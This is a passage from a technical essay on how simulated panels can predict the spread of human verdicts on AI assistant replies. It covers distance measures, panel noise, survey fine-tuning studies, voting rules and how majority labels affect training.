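Prediction A counts some people who like the reply as loving it. Prediction B counts the same people as finding it unacceptable, a much worse error, but only Wasserstein distance reflects the difference. Prediction C is closest to the truth by total variation, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a verdict that a tenth of the population gives. This severe penalty is useful to a developer who worries about overlooking a small group of strong objectors.

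The order of the options matters when verdicts run from less to more of something, as on scales of agreement or acceptability. It should not matter when people choose whether an assistant should comply, refuse or ask a question, since no option lies between the other two. A "don't know" has no natural place on a scale, so it needs separate treatment. Wasserstein distance also assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, but if a developer will block any reply rated 2 or lower, confusing a 2 with a 3 matters more than confusing a 4 with a 5.

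Whether a model looks useful can depend on the distance measure. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had language models simulate survey participants answering 59 economic questions and compared the resulting distributions with the real ones. One 32-billion-parameter model had an average total variation of 0.274, slightly worse than the 0.271 from assuming that every answer was equally popular. By Wasserstein distance, the model was clearly better than that assumption, scoring 0.443 against 0.582. It often missed the exact answer but put its probability on neighboring ones.

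### The noise in small panels

Developers rarely know the population's true share, so they score predictions against the share $s$ observed in a panel. If the $n$ members are random draws from the population, $s$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. Write the prediction error as $(q - p) + (p - s)$. Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross term, because $p - s$ averages zero, and leaves

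$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-s)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

For an evenly split population and a panel of twelve, the second term is 0.25/12, or about 0.021. Even a perfect prediction gets that score. A prediction that is off by 10 percentage points scores 0.031, and two thirds of that is noise.

The noise term does not contain $q$, so it adds the same amount to every prediction's expected score. The best prediction is still $p$, and a better model still has a better expected score, but the noise makes improvements look smaller. Halving an error from 10 points to 5 cuts the true squared error by 75% but the expected score by only 24%. Noise is also greatest on contested cases. Where 95% of people agree, it adds only 0.004, so an equally good model looks about five times worse on the even split. The developer can correct for this by subtracting $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ from each squared error,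 which on average removes exactly the noise term.

Cross-entropy is equally safe, since its expected value against an observed share is the same for every panel size, but absolute distance is not. Suppose 90% of a population approves and panels have five members. About 59% of panels will approve unanimously, so a model minimizes its expected absolute distance by predicting 100%. For yes-or-no verdicts, total variation and Wasserstein distance both equal this absolute distance. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that minimizing the Wasserstein distance to small samples can lead training away from the true distribution. It proposes the Cramér distance, which squares the gaps between cumulative fractions before adding them. This avoids the bias and still takes the order of the options into account.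 A developer with small panels can train on cross-entropy or the Cramér distance and keep Wasserstein distance for reporting results on large samples.

Researchers sometimes estimate the noise by comparing one group of people with another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split human answers to two psychological scales into random halves and found Wasserstein distances between the halves of 0.05 and 0.03. Simulated answers were on average 0.19 and 0.07 away from the human ones. On the first scale, most results ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 depending on the simulation's set-up, so some set-ups came about as close as a second human sample would. The noise is worse in small subgroups, and *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behavior, leaves out groups defined by more than one trait because they contain too few people.

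All of this assumes a new random panel for each case. If the same twelve people judge every case and happen to be stricter than the population, that bias does not average out across cases, and the model learns it.

### Predicting the vote count

Predicting a distribution over possible values of the share can help tell a divided population from an unsure model. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) do this with a model called betabin in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. For each text, the model outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can take many shapes. The predicted share is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger total $\alpha+\beta$ means more confidence in that prediction.

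Training makes the observed vote counts as probable as possible. If $k$ of $n$ people say yes, the model's probability for that count is

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\ n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two predictions for a panel of five, both with a share of 50%. With $\alpha = \beta = 50$, the model is nearly sure that the population is split, and it gives a 3 to 2 result one way or the other a probability of 61% and unanimity 7%. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, every share is equally likely, so a 3 to 2 result and unanimity each have a probability of one third. A panel that turns out unanimous costs the first prediction much more than the second. Over many cases, the model learns to claim a split only where panels do split.

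Predicting the spread of views works only if several people judge each case. Suppose a model is given one verdict per case, and half the verdicts are yes. People may be evenly split on every case, or they may unanimously approve half the cases and unanimously reject the rest. Two verdicts per case distinguish these situations, because the two disagree half the time in the first and never in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea into a series of tests that become more demanding as the number of verdicts per case grows.

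Pastor and Oostdijk used 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. The comparison model had the same text encoder but learned to predict only the fraction of yes votes.

| Measure | Fraction model | Betabin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict, macro F1 (higher is better) | 0.671 | 0.675 |
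| Average distance from the vote fraction | 0.323 | 0.282 |
| Calibration error | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Exact vote split reproduced | 14.6% | 23.8% |

The fraction model and betabin predicted the majority equally well, so a developer who tested only that would have seen no benefit from betabin. Its improvement came partly from predictions further from 0.5 on tweets where annotators mostly agreed. On 166 tweets, almost all of which had no yes votes, the median prediction was 0.47 for the fraction model and 0.17 for betabin. On 15 contested tweets, the medians were 0.59 and 0.51.

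Betabin was much less successful at predicting agreement that an enthymeme was present. At least four of the five annotators found one in 384 of the tweets used for development, but for 313 of these, none of the neural models tested, including betabin, confidently predicted a yes. Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the models rely on visible signs of argument, whereas readers supply the missing premise from background knowledge.

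The data also cover only two topics and use the same five annotators throughout. The formula treats those five as interchangeable draws from a population, yet one of them was about twelve times as likely as another to dissent when the other four agreed. The fraction model also used a reweighted form of cross-entropy, which may explain some of the gain in calibration. A developer would want the second number, $\alpha+\beta$, to identify tweets that the model fails to interpret, but the main comparisons concern the predicted share and don't establish that low values do this.

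### Questions the model has not seen

The tests that matter for a simulated panel use questions absent from training. Most of these tests come from opinion surveys, which publish how many people in each group gave each answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center. Each training example combined a question with one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and that group's distribution of answers. The model's prediction was the probability it gave to each answer letter, and the training loss was equivalent to cross-entropy.

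They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other waves of the survey and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances.

| Prediction | Unseen Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
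| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between a small model and one ten times its size by about two thirds on the Pew questions and a little under half on the General Social Survey, but neither model came close to the human noise level. The gains extended to groups missing from the training data, including age groups. More data helped at a diminishing rate, with a quarter of the training set producing about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models to 0.07.

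A smaller experiment shows that some of this improvement comes from correcting predictions that understate how much people disagree. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on 70% of a set of 1,506 Pew questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 over the whole set before training and 0.13 on the held-out test questions afterwards. Changing only the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's predictions more or less spread out, reduced the average to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

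In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models were no better than a prompted model at ranking questions by their average answer. They were better at ranking questions by how much the answers varied, but their rankings correlated with the real one at only 0.44 and 0.43.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured spread by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, this probability was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human figure for three of their four models. With enough fine-tuning data, all four came close to the human figure on three large surveys. That figure included people whose answers the models had trained on, so the comparison did not test the models on new questions. A model can also match the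 human spread but get the majority wrong, since a 60/40 split and a 40/60 split have the same probability of a match. And as the mega-study of digital twins showed, fine-tuning can widen the spread while predicting individuals' answers less well.

Jo's model did learn something about particular subjects. When he trained it on one topic and tested it on others, nearly every pairing improved, though how much depended on how closely the topics were related. Training on politics or COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that answers to new questions were harder to predict than answers from new countries. For a simulated panel, this suggests spending the budget on a wide range of cases before adding more populations. Fine-tuning also made Jo's model worse at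 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. That matters little if the model is only used for prediction, but it is a reason to keep the predictor separate from the assistant being trained.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026), the largest study, trained a model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how a group, such as women or people in one age band, will differ from it. On 278 new questions, nearly all from familiar surveys, its average total variation was 0.045, compared with 0.056 for using the national result for every group and 0.051 for a simple statistical model of each group's usual departures from that result. General-purpose models did better. On a sample of group results for new questions, Claude Opus 5.5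 scored 0.033 after seeing a few examples, while Imam's model scored 0.047. Imam's company sells a product based on the model, whose weights and training data are not public.

These errors are small partly because every model received the national answer, which a panel judging new cases wouldn't have. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the distribution of answers to their 59 economic questions without a reference answer, its average total variation was 0.142. The surveys and models differ, so the gap between 0.033 and 0.142 doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, but it suggests that predicting how a group departs from a known result is much easier than predicting the result itself.

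Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how the model was asked. A 32-billion-parameter chat model had an average total variation of 0.185 when asked to state the distribution, but 0.427 when it played individual participants and the researchers counted the answers. Its sampled answers therefore reflected how people divide less accurately than its direct estimates did. A developer using a chat model should ask for the fractions directly. This finding does not settle whether the assistant's own answers ought to reproduce those fractions.

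### Who disagrees

Even a perfect prediction of the share of people holding each view would not identify the dissenters or show whether the same people are outvoted every time. Gordon and colleagues' objection that a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees therefore applies in full. For example, a 60/40 split over a reply about sexual harassment seems to call for a different response if most of the objectors are women. Predicting separate distributions for named groups, as Suh and colleagues do, would reveal that pattern, but not divisions within the groups.

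The usual reply is that predicting distributions requires much less data from each person. Jury Learning needed at least 20 ratings from each person, along with their personal traits, whereas a distribution can be learned from twelve strangers who each judge one case and give no personal details. Xu and Jurgens note that a model can still make this kind of prediction when it has not observed every annotator. Suh and colleagues' method needs only published group results, and Imam's training data came mostly from such results too. Using them in Europe avoids much of the legal difficulty of handling records of identifiable people's politics, religion or health.

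Lower cost doesn't give a decision-maker the missing information, but the reply is stronger when combined with the evidence that individual predictions are weak. Predictions of who disagrees help only if they identify the right people, and the digital twins in the previous section mostly explained about a tenth or less of the variation in how people depart from the average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* accepts distributional accuracy as a useful goal when the quantity of interest is a summary of the population. If a developer needs to know whether the same people keep losing, it is safer to have one group of people judge many cases, count their actual verdicts, and use the predicted distribution for the rest.

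## Predicting the collective decision

A developer who only needs to know which side would win can train a simulated panel to predict just the majority outcome $m_i$. The model usually outputs the probability that more than half the panel approves ($m_i = 1$).

The argument for predicting the collective decision is that the developer convened the panel to decide how an assistant should behave, so the panel's decision has authority and the opinions of outvoted members do not. A simulated panel should therefore be trained on past decisions to predict new ones. This seems right for a committee with the power to settle a question, but a developer may have convened the panel only to learn what the public thinks. The panel's decision may also change with the voting rule, and a model may predict decisions better after training on other data.

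### What a stand-in has to preserve

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) defend the view that only the outcome matters. They studied groups of three to five people in the UK who each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers asked when a model could replace a participant. They argue that the model does not need to copy everything the person would write, because much of it has no effect on the result.

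Write $f(\pi, \tau)$ for the outcomes that a procedure $\tau$ produces from people who behave in the way $\pi$. Simulated people $\tilde{\pi}$ are perfect representatives of the real people $\pi^*$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi}, \tau)}\left[Q(\omega)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*, \tau)}\left[Q(\omega)\right]$$

for every procedure $\tau$ in some chosen set and every measure $Q$ of how good an outcome $\omega$ is for the participants.

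The more decision procedures a developer might use, the more closely a simulated panel must match the real one. Predicting the majority outcome is enough only if the developer is sure of keeping majority rule. In that case, a simulated panel that votes 12 to 0 perfectly represents a real panel that votes 7 to 5, because both reach the same decision. If the developer might later require two thirds, the difference matters, because seven votes out of twelve fall short of the eight needed.

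Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models on critiques by 1,828 participants and used them to write critiques on behalf of 462 others. Another model, rather than the participants, estimated the participants' agreement with the final statement. This estimated agreement fell little or not at all when the fine-tuned models replaced one participant or the whole group, but it fell significantly when the replacements were models without fine-tuning.

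In a second test, an automated judge compared the final statements with those based on the real critiques. Replacing one person's critique made little difference, even when the replacement was poor. Jarrett and colleagues attributed this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. If a procedure ignores dissenters, then, a developer who tests only outcomes would not notice that a simulation represents them badly.

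### A decision-maker or a sample

If the twelve members of a panel have the authority to settle a case, a 7 to 5 vote is the right answer by definition. If they are a sample of the public, the vote is only an estimate of what the public would decide. OpenAI's consultation was closer to sampling the public, since the company collected the participants' rankings and then chose which changes to adopt.

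The majority in a small sample often differs from the majority in the population. The table shows how random panels of twelve would vote at different levels of population support.

| Support in the population | Panel votes in favor | Panel ties | Panel votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.7% | 22.6% | 38.7% |
| 60% | 66.5% | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| 70% | 88.2% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

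Even with 60% support in the population, a third of panels fail to produce a majority in favor. A panel would need about 65 randomly chosen members to match the population's majority 95% of the time, and about 1,700 if support were 52%.

These errors also limit how well any model can score against panel decisions. Suppose 60% of the population takes one side on every case, and a model always predicts that side. The model would still disagree with 19% of the panels that reached a decision. A developer might spend a long time trying to fix the model when it was the panels that were wrong.

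The labels become even less consistent when different people judge different cases. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of two posts that contain the same phrase. Most of the annotators who see the first post find the phrase offensive, and most of those who see the second do not. Majority voting then labels one post as hate speech and the other as acceptable, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

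### The winner depends on the voting rule

Majority rule gives a clear answer when there are two options and no tie. With three or more options, there may be none that most people put first, and reasonable voting rules can produce different winners.

Suppose an assistant has three possible answers to the basic income question. Answer A concludes that the policy would help the economy, B lists the evidence without a conclusion, and C concludes that it would not. Five panel members rank them A, B, C. Four rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, C, A.

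| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The answer with the most first choices wins | A, with 5 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the answer with the fewest first choices, pass its votes to those members' next choices, and repeat | C, by 7 to 5 over A |
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | B, with 15 points to 11 for C and 10 for A |
| Copeland | The answer that wins the most head-to-head contests | B, which beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 4 |

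The panelists' opinions are the same in every row. A developer who stored only "the panel chose A" would be storing a result that depends as much on the use of plurality voting as on those opinions.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that keeps the voting rule separate from the predictions. It first learns a small number of scores that describe any response, such as how well it fits with respect for authority. Each person then gets a personal reward model, which is a weighted sum of those scores:

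$$R_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\, v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is response $x$'s score on dimension $k$, and $w_{jk}$ is how much person $j$ cares about that dimension. Adding someone to the panel requires estimating only $K$ weights, which takes few comparisons. When a user asks a question, the assistant drafts several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

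Freedman tested the idea on simulated people. She invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each with two factions, and gave them weights on six moral values, including care, equality, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way the true weights did. She then drew juries of 30 to choose among responses on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, repeating each draw 200 times.

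When all the jurors came from one century, the most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in seven of nine combinations of century and question. When juries mixed the centuries, it was the same for only one of the three questions. The table shows which response won most often with mixed juries and how often it won.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
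| Gender equality | No. 6 (55%) | No. 6 (67%) | No. 8 (66%) | No. 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | No. 4 (47%) | No. 4 (41%) | No. 6 (70%) | No. 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | No. 3 (63%) | No. 3 (88%) | No. 3 (93%) | No. 3 (81%) |

Plurality and instant runoff depend on first choices, while Borda and Copeland use the whole ranking and so favor responses that many jurors find tolerable. The percentages also show sampling error. Under plurality, the most frequent winner on marriage lost more than half the draws, so a developer who recruited another thirty people from the same population would often get a different answer. With only three questions and invented voters, the experiment can't show how often the rules would pick different winners on a real panel, but it suggests that the choice of rule matters most for the diverse panels that developers say they want.

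Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models tend to produce several near-copies of the same response. Under plurality, the copies split their supporters' votes and can all lose. Borda count is also worth considering because standard preference training implicitly applies it. Freedman's system applies the voting rule last, so a developer can switch rules without retraining, whereas a model trained to predict plurality winners would need new labels for a different rule.

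The system also removes old jurors. If it keeps only those recruited in the last $\omega$ periods, and the public's values move by at most $\delta$ per period, outdated views add at most $(\omega - 1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. A longer window reduces sampling error by keeping more jurors, but their views are older. A label that records only the winner can't be updated this way.

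### Majorities that contradict each other

Even simple majority rule can produce an incoherent set of decisions when questions are linked. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can all bear losing the raise.

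| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee finds one of the conditions unmet and, reasoning correctly from that, votes against giving up the raise. Yet a majority accepts each condition. The group would therefore keep the raise if it voted on the conclusion, but give it up, against the wishes of all three members, if it voted on the conditions and drew the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

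They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments on linked questions if it must accept any combination of consistent individual views, count everyone's views equally and treat every question in the same way. Groups usually give up the equal treatment of questions by letting either the reasons or the conclusion take priority.

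*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids the dilemma and gives consistent judgments if the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are the same as that person's. The three employees can't form such a row because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, where there is room for only two of them.

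Panels on AI behavior can have the same problem because developers want both general principles and verdicts on particular replies. Suppose a guideline tells an assistant to refuse a request if the request is likely to hurt someone and refusing would help prevent the harm. Four of twelve members think only the first condition is met, four think only the second is, and four think both are. The panel accepts each condition by 8 to 4 but rejects refusal by the same margin. If a model predicted all three majority outcomes correctly, its predictions would be that both conditions for refusal hold and that the assistant should not refuse.

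The shares of 67%, 67% and 33% don't contradict each other, because they describe a group of people rather than state a position. A contradiction appears only when the developer turns each share into a yes or no. A developer who wants decisions therefore has to choose, before collecting any labels, whether the panel votes on principles or on replies, and that choice can change what the assistant does.

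### Counting predicted verdicts

A developer who has settled on majority rule and a single question for each case can still predict the result in two ways. A model could predict the outcome directly, or a model of the individual members could predict their verdicts for the developer to count.

Rounding each prediction to the more likely verdict before counting votes can distort the total. Twelve 60% chances of approval become a 12 to 0 vote, although the expected number of yes votes is 7.2. Rounding can also change the winner. Suppose seven members are each 55% likely to approve and the other five are each 5% likely. Rounding produces a 7 to 5 vote in favor, but the expected number of yes votes is only 4.1, and if the members vote independently, the chance of a majority in favor is about 4%.

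The better method is to keep the probabilities and work out how often the panel would reach seven votes. When the members are independent and each approves with probability $q$, this is

$$\Pr(m = 1) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k} q^k (1-q)^{12-k}$$

which gives 66.5% for $q = 0.6$. When the probabilities differ between members, a computer can draw a random verdict for each one, count the votes and repeat this thousands of times.

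Both calculations assume that members' verdicts are independent given the predictor's probabilities. That is often false. For example, the reply may have a condescending tone that the predictor can't detect but every human notices. Suppose that half of the replies that look like this one to the predictor are fine, and each of the twelve members approves of them with probability 0.9. The other half are condescending, and each member approves of them with probability 0.3. The predicted 60% chance that each member approves is still correct, and the expected number of votes is still 7.2. But the panel almost always approves of the fine replies and almost never of the condescending ones, so the chance of a majority is about 52%, not 66.5%.

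In a more extreme case, a panel could approve unanimously a fifth of the time and otherwise split 6 to 6, with the sides varying so that each member approves 60% of the time. The chance of a majority would then be only 20%. Alternatively, seven or eight members could approve every time, in varying combinations, which would make a majority certain. Twelve correct probabilities of 60% are therefore compatible with any chance of a majority between 20% and 100%, and testing the individual predictions one at a time would not narrow that range.

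The dependence between panel members' verdicts is the best reason to predict the outcome directly. The labels come from real panels whose members reacted to the same reply, so they already reflect that dependence. A model of the whole vote count, such as the betabin model in the previous section, has the same advantage and also keeps the margin. Jury Learning showed signs of the dependence problem, since its averages kept the errors its jurors shared.

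### What a model learns from majority labels

A developer who wants to predict collective decisions can train a model on individual verdicts instead. *How many labelers do you have* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) mathematically compares training on the majority vote of several labelers with training on all of their separate labels.

In the basic version of their theory, $n$ labelers judge each item independently. A list of numbers $x$ describes the item, and each labeler says yes with probability

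$$\Pr(v = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^* \cdot x}}$$

The direction of $\theta^*$ determines which items get more yes than no votes, and its length determines how lopsided the votes are. A model needs only the direction to predict winners, but it needs both to predict shares.

Training on all the labels recovers both the direction and the length. Training on majority votes recovers the direction, but the estimated length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the model becomes more overconfident as the developer adds labelers. This happens because the model learns how often the *panel* says yes, and a panel's majority favors the more popular answer more often than a single person does. If a coin toss settles ties, a random panel of twelve says yes about 75% of the time when 60% of the population approves, and about 99% of the time when 80% approves. In log-odds (the logarithm of the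 chance of yes divided by the chance of no), the panel figures are about three times the population figures, close to $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$.

A probability of 99% is a good forecast of the panel's decision but a badly inflated estimate of public support, because a fifth of the population disapproves. A developer who has only the majority labels can't correct this error. Cheng and colleagues prove that different levels of individual agreement can produce the same majority labels.

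Majority labels also make learning slower. As the number of labelers $n$ grows, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to $1/n$ with all the labels, but only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with majority labels. Going from three labelers to twelve therefore cuts the variance to a quarter with all the labels and to a half with majority labels. Items near an even split are the most informative about where the boundary between yes and no lies. As the panel grows, its majority is in doubt only for items whose support is within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of one half, so fewer of the majority labels provide that information.

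This comparison assumes that the model uses the right curve to turn $\theta^* \cdot x$ into a probability. If the curve is wrong, adding labelers eventually stops helping the model that uses every label, while the majority-label model keeps improving at its slower rate. A majority depends mainly on whether support is above or below one half, so the curve's exact shape matters less. Cheng and colleagues also show that a developer can recover the faster rate by estimating the curve, or each labeler's reliability, and then training on all the labels.

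The experiments match the theory where the labels are noisy. One used 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, and another used 441 photographs on which no more than 90% of about 50 labelers agreed. Adding labelers improved both methods in each experiment, but training on all the labels gave fewer classification errors and better-calibrated probabilities. The methods barely differed on the full set that the 441 photographs came from, because the labelers were unanimous about more than 80% of the images.

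The theory suits tasks like identifying birds better than value judgments. It allows some labelers to be more reliable than others but assumes they all share the same $\theta^*$, so for every item there is one answer that each labeler is more likely than not to give. A panel whose members want opposite things from an assistant violates that assumption. For such a panel, the theory does not guarantee the speed of full labels or the robustness of majority labels, so choosing between them is an empirical question.

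Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict the majority label and another with a separate output for each annotator, then counted the second model's predicted verdicts. On seven subjective yes-or-no tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions, counting did as well as direct prediction or better. Disagreement among the predicted verdicts also tracked real disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did. In the hate speech data, about three of the 18 annotators judged each post. The model counted predicted votes from all 18, so some of its apparent errors may have come from which annotators happened to judge the post.

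Belay and colleagues found that training a separate model for each annotator and counting the predictions as votes can do worse than training on majority labels. The separate models did better in only seven of 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In three of those seven, the majority-trained model scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving every text the most common label, so it had apparently learned nothing and was easy to beat.

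The separate models had too little data. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, one annotator had labeled 7,982 texts and another only 676. Belay and colleagues instead grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained one model with a shared text component and an output for each group. This approach beat majority training in all 15 datasets. The weak baselines inflate some of these gains, but pooling labels from similar annotators clearly helped.

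Grouping annotators can misrepresent the majority, because most groups can reach a verdict that most people reject. The eleven Nigerian Pidgin annotators fell into groups of three, three and five. If all eleven judged the same text, two people in each of the smaller groups could decide their group's verdict, and those four would determine the result by two groups to one even if the other seven people disagreed.

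### Individual and collective accuracy

Two studies measured how well language models predict both individual choices and collective results. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 simulated voters from survey data and compared their choices with those of the real people. Individual choices matched 84.5% of the time in US presidential elections with two candidates. They matched only 5.7% of the time in a Swiss city's vote on how to spend part of its budget, where people chose among many projects, and 28% of the time in an earlier survey on a hypothetical version of that vote.

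The collective results of the budget votes were closer, but how close depended on the voting rule. The simplest rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Another, called *equal shares*, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. With equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the collective match averaged 69.9%, much higher than with the simple rule. Equal shares tends to fund more and cheaper projects, so two lists of winners are more likely to overlap. Even when Majumdar and colleagues compared the same number of winners, its match was 22.8% higher. The voting rule therefore affects how accurate a simulated panel appears, independently of how well the model predicts individual votes.

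The ballot format also affected simulated voters more than real ones. Real voters' choices were 97.1% consistent whether they picked one project, approved several or distributed points, compared with 74.3% for voters simulated by GPT-4o mini. A developer who changes how a simulated panel votes may therefore also change its predictions.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. *Augmented democracy* is the idea that software agents could vote on detailed policies on behalf of citizens. In the experiment, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the other half from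 their political orientation, age, sex, education and location. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted choices more accurately than the rule that people always choose the policies of the candidate on their own side. These models are several generations old.

To measure collective preferences, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each policy's win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that it won. They then compared the win rates from a small random sample with those of all 267 participants. With 5% of the participants, the sample's win rates explained about 30% of the variance in the full group's. Adding a language model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample included 25% of the participants, adding predictions raised the variance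 explained by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

A 5% sample is about 13 people, close to the size of the panel in the running example, so the result looks encouraging for small panels. Part of the gain probably comes from smoothing. Thirteen people making about 33 choices each give each policy only about 13 comparisons on average, so its win rate is very noisy. A model that combines evidence across similar policies and people can remove much of that noise without predicting any individual well. It is also easier to score well on this measure than to predict majority decisions. The score would be high if the policies were in roughly the right order, even if the model overestimated support for every policy near the middle and reversed some close contests.

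All six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated people more accurately than those of other people. If the mistakes about conservatives tend to favor the same policies, adding more simulated conservatives will repeat the error and make the predicted majority more stable but no more accurate.

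## Distributional pluralism and the answers a trained model gives

Suppose a simulated panel correctly predicts that 60% of a population would answer a question with A and 40% with B. A developer who uses the panel to train an assistant must still decide how often the assistant should give each answer. It could always give A, or it could match the population and give A 60% of the time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the second option *distributional pluralism*, meaning that for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as a stated population is.

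An accurate simulated panel does not make the assistant distributionally pluralistic. If the reward for each answer is its predicted share, the policy gets the most reward by always giving the answer with the largest share, just as it does when rewarded for matching individual people's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens even with a 51/49 split, and that a perfect reward model does not prevent it. An inaccurate panel can also produce a distributionally pluralistic assistant. If the true split is 60/40 and the panel predicts 70/30, the policy still answers 60/40 under some training settings.

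### How a reward becomes a mix of answers

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the policy it started as, $\pi_0$. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

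where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

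Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the standard exponential formula:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With two answers, the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves the odds of A against B:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

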